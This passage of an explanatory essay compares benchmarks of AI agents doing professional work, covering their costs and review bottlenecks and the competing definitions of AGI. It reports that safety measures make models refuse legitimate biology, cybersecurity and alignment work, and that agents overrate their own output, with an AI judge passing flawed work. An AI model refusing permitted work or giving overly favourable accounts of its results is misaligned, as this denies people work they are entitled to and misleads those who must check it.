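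In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the first published figure, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers could finish. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, or 38 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. All three models are older than the ones Epoch tested, so the best systems of late 2026 may well do better.

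Part of this sixfold rise came from changes to the test setup. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first round of tests had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. In 2026 they had up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. The Center also capped spending at $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The fairest comparison is therefore between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which were tested in the same setup. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects.

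The 2026 setup, which holds the record on this test, also used two agents. The Center had found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so it added a second agent as a critic. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks everything against the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises the work until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The Center reports that the critic improves results, but it gives no scores without one, so the gain is unclear.

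The critic missed some flaws. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center judged the result unprofessional. In a bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

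An AI reviewer could easily accept that picture, because finding the problem requires opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting the shapes. The Center built an AI judge to see whether it could replace human judges, and adjusted it on older models until it accepted about 3% of their work, as people did. On the newer models, the AI judge accepted more than twice as much work as people did: 17.9% versus 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% versus 8.3% for Opus 4.8.

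If those percentages cover all 240 projects, the AI judge accepted 43 pieces of work by GPT-5.5, at least 28 of which the human judges had rejected. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help researchers track progress. But a design agency that relied on it to decide what to send to clients would mostly send bad work.

The agents may not save a client much money either. If every project reached its $150 cap, running Fable 5 on all 240 would cost $36,000 and produce 38 acceptable pieces of work, at about $950 each. The same calculation for Opus 4.8, with its $50 cap, gives $600 each, which is what the freelancers charged on average. Most projects stayed under the cap, so the actual costs are lower, but a client would also have to pay someone to pick out the acceptable work.

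Unlike in METR's tests, agents did not do worse on projects that took people longer. In minutes, they could finish some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a video game by playing it in real time, both of which a skilled person can do fairly quickly.

### Why other tests give such different scores

In February 2026, when the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 4%, GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark. The benchmark covers 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, all of them occupations in which people do much of the work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. For example, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a customer, and a government service representative emails an answer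 to a question about a retirement savings plan. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%.

OpenAI has since moved to a second version of the test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports a 6.2-point gain on it for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Differences in the kind of work explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well. The freelance projects often require images, sound and graphical software, and the Center considers operating such software one of the weakest skills of current agents. Agents may be getting better at it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The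 earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

GDPval tasks are also shorter, averaging seven hours, but length can't be the whole explanation. Tasks in *APEX-Agents*, a benchmark from the company Mercor, take experts only about two hours, yet the best score in February was 30%. Its agents do the work of an investment banking analyst, a management consultant or a corporate lawyer. They have to find what they need among duplicate files and documents about unrelated clients, whereas GDPval and the Remote Labor Index provide only the relevant material. The extra files may make the tasks harder, but the developers also revised the tasks to make them difficult for models, so the score doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the files.

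Self-contained instructions are more realistic for freelancers than for employees, since a freelancer often knows little about the client's business. But freelancers can ask questions and show the client a draft. In all three benchmarks, an agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one set of files, with no chance to ask questions or get feedback in between. At the bicycle maker, the manager might look at the first page of the report and explain that she meant bikes for delivery companies, not families.

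A GDPval expert's preference for the AI's work doesn't necessarily mean that a client would pay for it, because the professional's version might be poor too. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how much the experts think like paying customers, or how much they respond to superficial qualities such as neat formatting.

Agents' Last Exam shows how a change in grading can make results hard to compare. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched this benchmark in June 2026 with more than 300 experts. It covers long workflows in 55 occupations. At launch, GPT-5.5 led with 24.0% running in the Codex scaffold, and Fable 5 scored 22.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Many models failed every task in the hardest group. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* puts the average success rate on those tasks at 2.6%.

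In OpenAI's November figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the same benchmark, but those scores include partial credit for unfinished work. A model can raise such a score without completing any more tasks, so the lead is weak evidence of how many more jobs an employer could hand over. A model's rank also depends heavily on the type of work. In the launch results, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, but Fable 5 succeeded two and a half times as often on the freelance projects.

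SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, thinks benchmarks like GDPval and Agents' Last Exam test the wrong occupations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that a test of the most advanced models should concentrate on fields where those models are most valuable, because many ordinary tasks don't justify the price. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, quantitative trading, biology, law and software engineering. It leaves out government and real estate.

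GDPx is much harder than GDPval. When GDPx launched on November 1, the best model scored 12%. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%. Models lose some points because safety measures block work on biology, cybersecurity or AI alignment. An employer in one of those fields can't use a model that refuses the work, but the refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. Scores are also low because law and finance tasks normally earn full marks or none.

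| Test | Work | System tested | What the score measures | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks at a research institute | One model | Share of the employer's criteria met | 65% (October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | One agent and a critic | Work at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval, first version | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | One model with tools | Wins and ties against a professional | 74% (February 2026) |
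| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | One agent | Answers that an AI grader accepts | 30% (February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long workflows in 55 occupations | One model in a scaffold | Tasks passed | 24.0% (June 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 specialised fields | One model | Full or partial marks, depending on the field | 19.3% (November 2026) |

Miessler's standard is an average knowledge worker. GDPval covers the most suitable range of occupations for that standard, but it also leaves out more of what makes office work difficult than the other benchmarks do. A high score on GDPx would be better evidence that AI could replace a chip designer than that it could replace a customer service worker at a bank.

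### A panel of AI diagnosticians

None of these results compares a team with a single agent on the same professional work. Microsoft made that comparison in medicine and also tested human doctors. In June 2025 it described the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, which simulates a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading theory. A fourth tracks cost, and a fifth checks for mistakes. A single model plays all five parts, and users see the panel as one product.

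Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step diagnostic exercises. A panel of AI agents starts with a short description of the patient and can then ask questions, order tests at a listed price, or give a final diagnosis. In its most accurate configuration, using OpenAI's o3 model, the panel diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly. Twenty-one practising doctors from the United States and Britain, each with five to 20 years' experience, averaged 20% on some of the same cases.

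The doctors were generalists and had to work without colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI. The journal publishes cases like these because they are unusual, and in practice a family doctor would look things up or refer such a patient to a specialist. The comparison shows that the system was much better at solving medical puzzles than generalists working from memory. It doesn't show how the system would compare with doctors in a hospital, or whether it would do well with ordinary patients, most of whom have common illnesses.

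The panel's advantage over a single agent is smaller. o3 alone solved about 79% of the cases, while a cheaper configuration of the panel solved about 80% with tests that cost roughly 70% less. Much of the panel's benefit came from reaching the same diagnoses with fewer or cheaper tests, which a hospital would value. This result is weaker evidence that a group of agents can diagnose illnesses that one agent can't.

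### Which kinds of work pass

Clients and employers are most likely to accept research, writing, analysis or code produced from instructions that contain everything the agent needs. Agents fail much more often when the client cares how something looks, when the standard exists only in examples of earlier work, or when someone has to decide what a result means. In the cargo bike report, the manager could probably use the price table after a few spot checks. She would be more likely to send back the design, and she would have good reason to question the recommendation on whether to enter the market.

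The share of acceptable work is growing quickly from a low base. On the Remote Labor Index, a client would have accepted the best agent's work on one freelance project in 40 in October 2025, and on about one in six by the following July. That is a doubling about every three months, though some of the rise came from longer time limits and better software rather than better models. On GDPx, the best score for an Anthropic model rose from 12% to 16.4% within a month. Progress at Epoch has been slower. Between February and November, AI went from failing everything Ho tried to making basic charts that Epoch could use, but it still couldn't do the harder tasks.

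## What separates completing tasks from holding a job?

All of those tests began with an assignment that someone else had written. An analyst at the bicycle maker might spend a week on the cargo bike report. In other weeks she notices that customers are returning one model more often and decides to find out why. She has learned that the sales team counts a bike as sold when it leaves the warehouse, while the finance team waits for the payment. She gets figures out of a regional manager who hates sending them. It will take two years to find out whether some of her recommendations were right. If a number in her report is wrong, her manager will ask her about it.

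### Finding out what needs doing

Lee points out that in real workplaces, it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing, goals change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. We can learn little about how agents would handle this part of a job from their success rates on delegated tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, but researchers had already decided that those tasks were worth doing and that an agent might manage them.

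The more direct evidence comes mostly from AI companies. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff told METR their research advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, though there are signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more. METR (2026) also cites a small survey in the Claude Mythos Preview system card that asked about a job instead of a task. Four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher if developers spent three months improving its scaffold.

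### Judging without quick feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a model by strengthening whatever behaviour led to good results, and it works best when those results come quickly. A program passes or fails its tests within minutes. But if the analyst recommends selling in Italy, the company will wait years to see how sales turn out, and it will never know how it would have done by staying away. Newsroom America describes this as a reason for AI's uneven progress, since reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

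The November tests by Kinniment and colleagues included this kind of judgement, and models did poorly at both designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. The philosophy test is better evidence of a gap between models and people, because many evaluations proposed by people are useless too. The analyst's recommendation on Italy is a different sort of task, but it has no automatic score either.

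Employers also have trouble judging people on such work, which Lee gives as one reason it is hard to measure AI on it. A company can keep a poor forecaster for years without noticing, and it could do the same with a poor AI agent, which it might copy into every department in the meantime.

### Notes instead of experience

The analyst probably wasn't worth her salary in her first month, but the company expected her to improve. The parameters of an agent's model normally stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, so on its 200th day the agent has the same underlying abilities as on its first, plus any notes its scaffold has kept.

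Notes can be very useful. The scaffold saves them as text files about past work and loads the ones that seem relevant into the context window. A note that sales and finance count bikes differently would prevent a mistake that a new employee might make for weeks, and it would still be there after the analyst left.

An essay by Pathways AI explains why notes may not be enough. The scaffold has to find the right note at the right moment, and Claude's memory sometimes retrieves an irrelevant one, so that an answer about fruit flies ends with a remark about the user's job search. The relevant material can also far exceed a context window of a million tokens. The hardest problem is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. The analyst may sense that a distributor's forecast is too optimistic but be unable to say how she knows. Even carefully structured interviews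 with experts usually fail to get most of this knowledge into text.

The alternative is to update the model's parameters regularly, perhaps every night, using what happened that day. Somebody would have to score the day's work, which is hard for the same reason that judgement is hard to train. New training can also overwrite what the model knew before, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Reinforcement learning usually needs many examples, so one user's work may not provide enough.

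A team of agents with shared memory has one big advantage over a human department: a lesson that one agent writes down can reach all the others at once. In the *AgentFugue* experiment, copies of a model did better when they shared partial findings, but they were working on single searches, not learning a job over months. Shared memory also lacks whatever nobody has managed to write down, no matter how many agents read it.

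Pathways AI describes a deeper kind of sharing, in which copies of a model learn separately and the developer then averages their parameters. Merging models often preserves much of what each one could do. But merging would only spread what the copies had learned, and they would still need a way to learn from their daily work.

### Dealing with people and answering for mistakes

There is less evidence on how agents deal with colleagues. Communication was the strongest category in OpenAI's figures, but getting numbers from a reluctant manager is harder than writing a polite request. An agent that serves a whole department also takes instructions from many people. Anyone in a Slack channel can instruct Claude Tag, for example, and Pathways AI warns that such systems may receive conflicting instructions. A human analyst who received them might know which manager to listen to, or get the two managers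 to talk.

A company can correct an agent or stop using it, but a person still has to answer for the report. In May 2026, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) argued that a new record for autonomy wouldn't by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

Programmers normally review each other's changes to software before accepting them, so researchers can measure how much checking people do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For developers who ran fleets of agents, the share fell below 30%. Their work already received less review in early 2024, at about 50%, so agents can explain only part of the difference.

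### When agents joined a software company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for others to accept.

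The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't reached the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes the company later reversed did not rise.

AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record and with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was a 46% gain. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using the tools and kept rising with further use. Better models may explain some of that later growth, but the study couldn't separate their effect. Some of it probably also came from developers learning on the job what to give the agents and how.

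Reviewers had trouble keeping up because the company had three times as many pull requests as before but only one and a half times as many reviewers, which doubled each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without any comment stayed at about half. Someone who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully, or may be taking responsibility for something they barely looked at.

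The steady rate of reversals is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it would not reveal slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands well enough to change. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable for AI, with no limits on how much developers could use it. Even there, the gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Older projects may depend more on what long-serving staff remember, though they also used older technology.

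### More code than software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looks beyond a single company to more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. With autonomous agents added to earlier tools, coding activity rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and the number of releases, meaning finished versions that people can use, by 30%. The gains also shrank between writing code and releasing it with the previous generation of tools, in which a developer directs an agent interactively. According to Quartz (2026), developers using those tools wrote 741% more lines of code, submitted 65% more code for review and released 20% more software.

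Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a *weak-link* model, in which the slowest stage holds back the rest. Someone still has to combine the changes, review them and decide what to release. The researchers estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which is low enough that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

A simple example shows how tight such a bottleneck can be. Let C be the amount of coding and H the amount of human work on everything else, with both equal to 1 before AI. If they matter equally, the standard formula with this elasticity is

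output = (½ × C^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Raising C by 180%, to 2.8, increases output by only 24%, and even unlimited coding would increase it by only 26%. Raising C to 2.8 and also doubling H would increase output by 127%. These figures assume equal weights, though the 24% increase is close to the 30% rise in releases. In this example, agents that could take over reviewing and deciding would add far more to output than agents that wrote still more code.

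Releases are an imperfect measure, because one release can contain a few changes or hundreds. Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no rise in total usage. The extra apps may not have been very good, or people may have limited time for apps.

Large gains are possible despite bottlenecks. METR estimated that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, Infobae reports. Employees had guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. A bottleneck would produce such a large gap between individual speed and company progress, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

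Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which suggests that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

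### What agents cost beside a salary

Running an agent usually costs far less than paying a person. Redwood Research estimates that leading models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks at their 50% time horizon. But half of the attempts at these tasks fail, and an employer has to pay someone to find the failures and redo the work.

The table below applies this to a year of such tasks at Miessler's salary of $87,342. It assumes that checking costs 15% as much as doing the work, that the checker catches every failure, and that a person redoes each failed task from the beginning. The team costs four times as much to run as the single agent, roughly the ratio in Anthropic's 2025 data.

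| Annual cost | One agent, 50% success | Team, 50% success | Team, 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | $2,600 | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| Human checking | $13,100 | $13,100 | $13,100 |
| Redoing failed work | $43,700 | $43,700 | $17,500 |
| **Total** | **$59,400** | **$67,300** | **$41,100** |

Under these assumptions, a team is worth its extra cost if it raises the success rate by more than nine percentage points. The cost of checking matters more than the price of tokens. Fifteen percent may be enough to check a price table with links, but checking whether the company should enter the Italian market might mean repeating most of the analysis.

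At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The number of pull requests grew much more slowly, so the AI cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Still, $856 would pay for less than six hours of a programmer's time at $150 an hour.

OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, twice the $300,000 that METR assumes for a junior AI researcher's salary. The agent figures use list prices, and OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models. But it pays for the agents on top of salaries, so it must value them for something other than reducing staff costs.

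### How far the same money goes

A salary comparison works poorly for work such as research, where spending more produces a better result. For such work, METR proposed the *expenditure horizon* in July 2026. This is the budget at which an agent achieves as much as people would with the same money. The agent is the better choice only on smaller budgets.

METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Based mainly on interviews with two leading contributors, it estimated that making the training 1% faster takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. It then let six models work alone for up to five days, with up to $10,000 each for tokens and experiments.

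Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest expenditure horizon, at $3,300. At that spending level, it matched the 1.3% improvement that human work would have produced for the same money. But its final version was only about 1.5% faster than the starting point, whereas $10,000 of human work would have produced a speedup of about 4%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, and two older models made no real progress.

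The result depends heavily on the estimate of human effort. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. One contributor said he had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which METR left out. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported. Counting those hours would raise the estimate of human effort and make the agents look better. The hours also suggest that much of a researcher's work can happen outside anything that looks like a task.

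GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly by changing the same few settings. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas would be acceptable but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, and even newer models exist. METR also did not test teams, or people working with agents, who might well do better than either alone.

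### Doing without the job

So far the comparison has assumed that a system must fit into a job designed for a person. Cosmos Institute's *Faster Horses* argues against imagining it this way. In the essay's example of a new software feature, one agent drafts the design, another attacks it, and a third checks it against data laws. None of these agents has a role much like a programmer's.

The bicycle maker could reorganise in the same way. Perhaps the analyst writes a monthly sales report because managers can't easily search the data themselves. If they can ask an agent instead, nobody needs the report, and it no longer matters that the agent could not have learned which manager reads only the first page. The company could then eliminate her job without a system that can do all of it.

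Some evidence suggests that firms will change how they work. The company in the study by He and colleagues automated most of its reviews without waiting for an AI reviewer as good as a person. In a survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and it reports a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. This suggests that they value the agents highly, but the trade assumes that the other 60% would still be there to direct them.

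Cosmos Institute concedes that permissions, budgets, compliance and accountability favour fitting agents into existing ways of working. It also argues that a drop-in worker would lack the tacit knowledge that competence depends on. A network of agents would have the same problem. Even if the bicycle maker abolishes the monthly report, someone still has to know that sales and finance count bikes differently.

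## Should such a system count as general intelligence?

Suppose developers solve these problems, and the bank's department of agents handles customers for a year without human staff. Miessler would call the department AGI. Others might not, because experts have never agreed on what should qualify, as Bergmann and Downie (2024) write in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*

Two imaginary products, each a team of agents sold as one product, help show where the definitions differ. The *service system* is the bank's department, which does customer service as well as the staff it replaced and does nothing else. The *office system* does most desk jobs, from bookkeeping to market research, about as well as a typical person in each.

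### Judging by the work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The service system doesn't qualify because it covers only one occupation. The office system might not qualify either, since it only matches typical employees rather than outperforming them. It also can't do physical work such as driving a truck or nursing a patient, although Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, suspect that OpenAI didn't mean to include physical work, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. The charter also uses the plural "systems", so a collection of separate products could arguably qualify.

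Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate performance and breadth separately. A *Competent* system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an *Expert* one reaches the 90th percentile, an *Exceptional* one reaches the 99th, and a *Superhuman* one outperforms everyone. They compare systems with people who have the relevant skill, so a bookkeeping agent is compared with bookkeepers. They classify breadth as either narrow or general. The service system is therefore Competent Narrow AI, and it would still be narrow even if it were the best in the world at customer service.

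The office system could be a Competent AGI, the level that Morris and colleagues think best fits most other definitions. But they also require a system to ask a person for help when needed and to learn new tasks, so one that did forty jobs well but could never learn another would not qualify.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that two categories of breadth are too few for products like these. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed five degrees of generality, based on the range of tasks an agent has mastered. Such a scale can record progress from one job to ten, but someone still has to decide where "general" begins.

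Ethan Mollick defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer, and he points out that this leaves out most actual jobs. In November 2026 he tried Claude Fable 5.2 on several unrelated projects for One Useful Thing and concluded that it was "almost" AGI, or what he calls *jagged AGI*. Its abilities are broad and often expert but uneven, and it still falls well behind people at parts of many tasks.

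Fable turned a small light-up keyboard into a games console with six games on the first attempt, although Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. It also wrote a business plan that would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had written it. A website it built about a famously hard literature course was accurate but joyless, and Mollick had to point out the problems himself, even though Fable had used other agents as critics and fact-checkers. When it wrote a research paper, it answered every criticism with another analysis and cut nothing, so the paper grew to 182 pages.

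"Jagged AGI" describes how uneven a system's abilities are better than it describes their level. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay written after OpenAI released o3 in spring 2025, reports that Mollick had already given o3 the same label, though Fable 5.2 is far more capable.

### Judging by the ability to adapt

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, they explain that an intelligent agent must cope with a range of situations that nobody can fully anticipate. The service system would score poorly by this definition, and the office system would score better.

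Their definition also has a mathematical form. An agent's intelligence is the sum, over every environment that a computer could simulate, of

2^(−K) × V

V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 30 bits about one in a billion. A bank and its customers would take far more than 30 bits to describe, so office work would add almost nothing to either system's score. Their scores would come from very simple puzzles. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the measure is purely theoretical and unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The measure also has no threshold at which an agent becomes AGI.

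In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define intelligence solely by how well a system performs in many environments, and they reject adding limits on resources. Under this definition, a swarm of 10,000 agents would therefore get the same credit as a single agent for the same result.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. He argues that developers can produce almost any level of skill at a known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. Skill gained this way is weak evidence that the system could learn something else.

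Suppose two systems learn to process insurance claims equally well. One reads the insurer's manual and works through 200 claims. The other needs engineers to design three new agents and train them on 200,000 old claims. By Chollet's definition, the first system is much more intelligent, though a customer who saw only the finished work could not tell them apart. We therefore can't judge whether the office system is generally intelligent from its forty jobs without knowing what it took to teach it each one.

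### Judging by ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychologists' tests of human ability to cover ten equally weighted areas. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026 the project's website listed no model newer than GPT-5, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

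Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". Their tests include keeping a musical beat, which few desk jobs need, but leave out the specialised knowledge that most jobs need. So the office system could lose marks on rhythm, and a system with a perfect score might be unable to handle a disputed card payment.

Averaging the ten scores can overstate what a team can do. Ten specialists, each perfect in one area and useless in the other nine, would score 10% each, but a router that sends every question to the right specialist would bring the team to 100%. The team might still be unable to do anything that needs two abilities at once, such as explaining a chart aloud.

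An average can also hide a complete lack of one ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average with a measure of how coherent the abilities are. The harmonic mean that Imas and colleagues used for the coder and the writer would give GPT-5 a score of zero.

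Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also lists ten abilities, but two of them, problem solving and social cognition, involve using several of the others together. It proposes comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and reporting a separate result for each ability instead of an average. A system that fell below the median person on even one ability would probably struggle with some real work.

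Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a product as a whole, including any built-in tools and modules, which would allow a team of agents to take the test. They accept the awkward consequence that a model appears more intelligent when it gets a better scaffold, much as a person might with a calculator. For example, if the service system remembers a customer's last complaint by looking it up in a shared file, the test measures its ability to search. Reynolds thinks such retrieval only fakes persistence. That wouldn't matter to the bank as long as the agents found the right note, but it would matter when they needed something nobody had written down.

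| Definition | Service system | Office system |
|---|---|---|
| Miessler | AGI, if the job is as demanding as an average knowledge worker's | AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | Not AGI, because it does one occupation | AGI only if it outperforms people and physical work doesn't count |
| Morris and colleagues | Competent Narrow AI | Competent AGI, if it can also learn new tasks |
| Mollick | Not AGI, because it does too few tasks | AGI, or jagged AGI if it is weak at important parts of its tasks |
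| Legg and Hutter | Little breadth | More breadth, but no threshold to pass |
| Chollet | Unknown, because skill at a known job proves little | Depends on how much knowledge and training each job took |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Unlikely, because the job needs only some of the ten abilities | Unknown, because office work doesn't test all ten |

### A shelf of specialists

Miessler would call a bank's customer service system and its accounting system AGI even if neither could do the other's job, just as a career accountant doesn't have to be able to run customer service.

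His comparison is somewhat persuasive. No one person can do most economically valuable work, so no individual meets the standard of breadth in OpenAI's charter. If people still count as generally intelligent, it must be for some reason other than already knowing how to do most jobs.

A better explanation is that people can learn. The accountant could have gone into customer service, and with some retraining she still could. If the accounting system can't do the same, it has skills like hers but lacks the general ability that let her acquire them. A bank that bought forty such products would have a *broad* collection, covering a long list of jobs, whereas a *general* system could also handle jobs that weren't on the list.

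A collection of specialist AI products can fall short of general intelligence even within familiar work, because some problems span two specialties. Resolving a customer's complaint about a fee that a bank recorded in the wrong account takes some knowledge of both customer service and accounting. Forty products make 780 possible pairs, and developers can't prepare for every problem that falls between two of them. A single chat window that only passed each request to a specialist would make the collection easier to use but no more general. The collection would become more general if it could combine specialists in ways nobody had planned, or train a new one when none fitted.

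Miessler's later argument that an office job requires generality helps his case. But if the customer service product is that general, the bank should be able to move it to accounting. If the bank can't, the product is probably less general than it looked.

### Is a network one intelligence?

The definitions by Morris and colleagues and by Legg and Hutter do not require a general intelligence to be an individual agent, because they are based on what a system does, not how it is built. Kalesha Bullard, a research scientist at DeepMind, pointed out in her talk *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment* that people usually define AGI in terms of an individual agent. Even a team that could learn any desk job might therefore seem to be many intelligences instead of one. But the brain also has specialised parts, as Burnell and colleagues note, and we still consider a person to be one intelligence.

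Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) that intelligence has always been social. They cite a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and they consider the accounting system as a whole more intelligent than he was. They also point to corporations, which have a single legal standing and act in ways that no member fully controls.

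Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate debates in their written reasoning, with different perspectives that question and correct each other. Nobody had trained the models to do this, and strengthening the debates made the models more accurate on hard problems. If a single model already reasons like a group, the distinction between a model and a team looks less important. But the perspectives within a model share one context window, while separate agents have to pass messages and can lose information when they do.

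The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a more precise test in their theory of group agency. A group is an agent if it has something like beliefs and goals and can act on them. Tomašev and colleagues draw on this theory and add that a group's beliefs and goals may differ from those of its members.

That can happen with just three agents. Suppose they agree that the bicycle maker should enter the Italian market only if demand is growing *and* the subsidies will last. They vote on each question.

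| | Is demand growing? | Will the subsidies last? | Should the company enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

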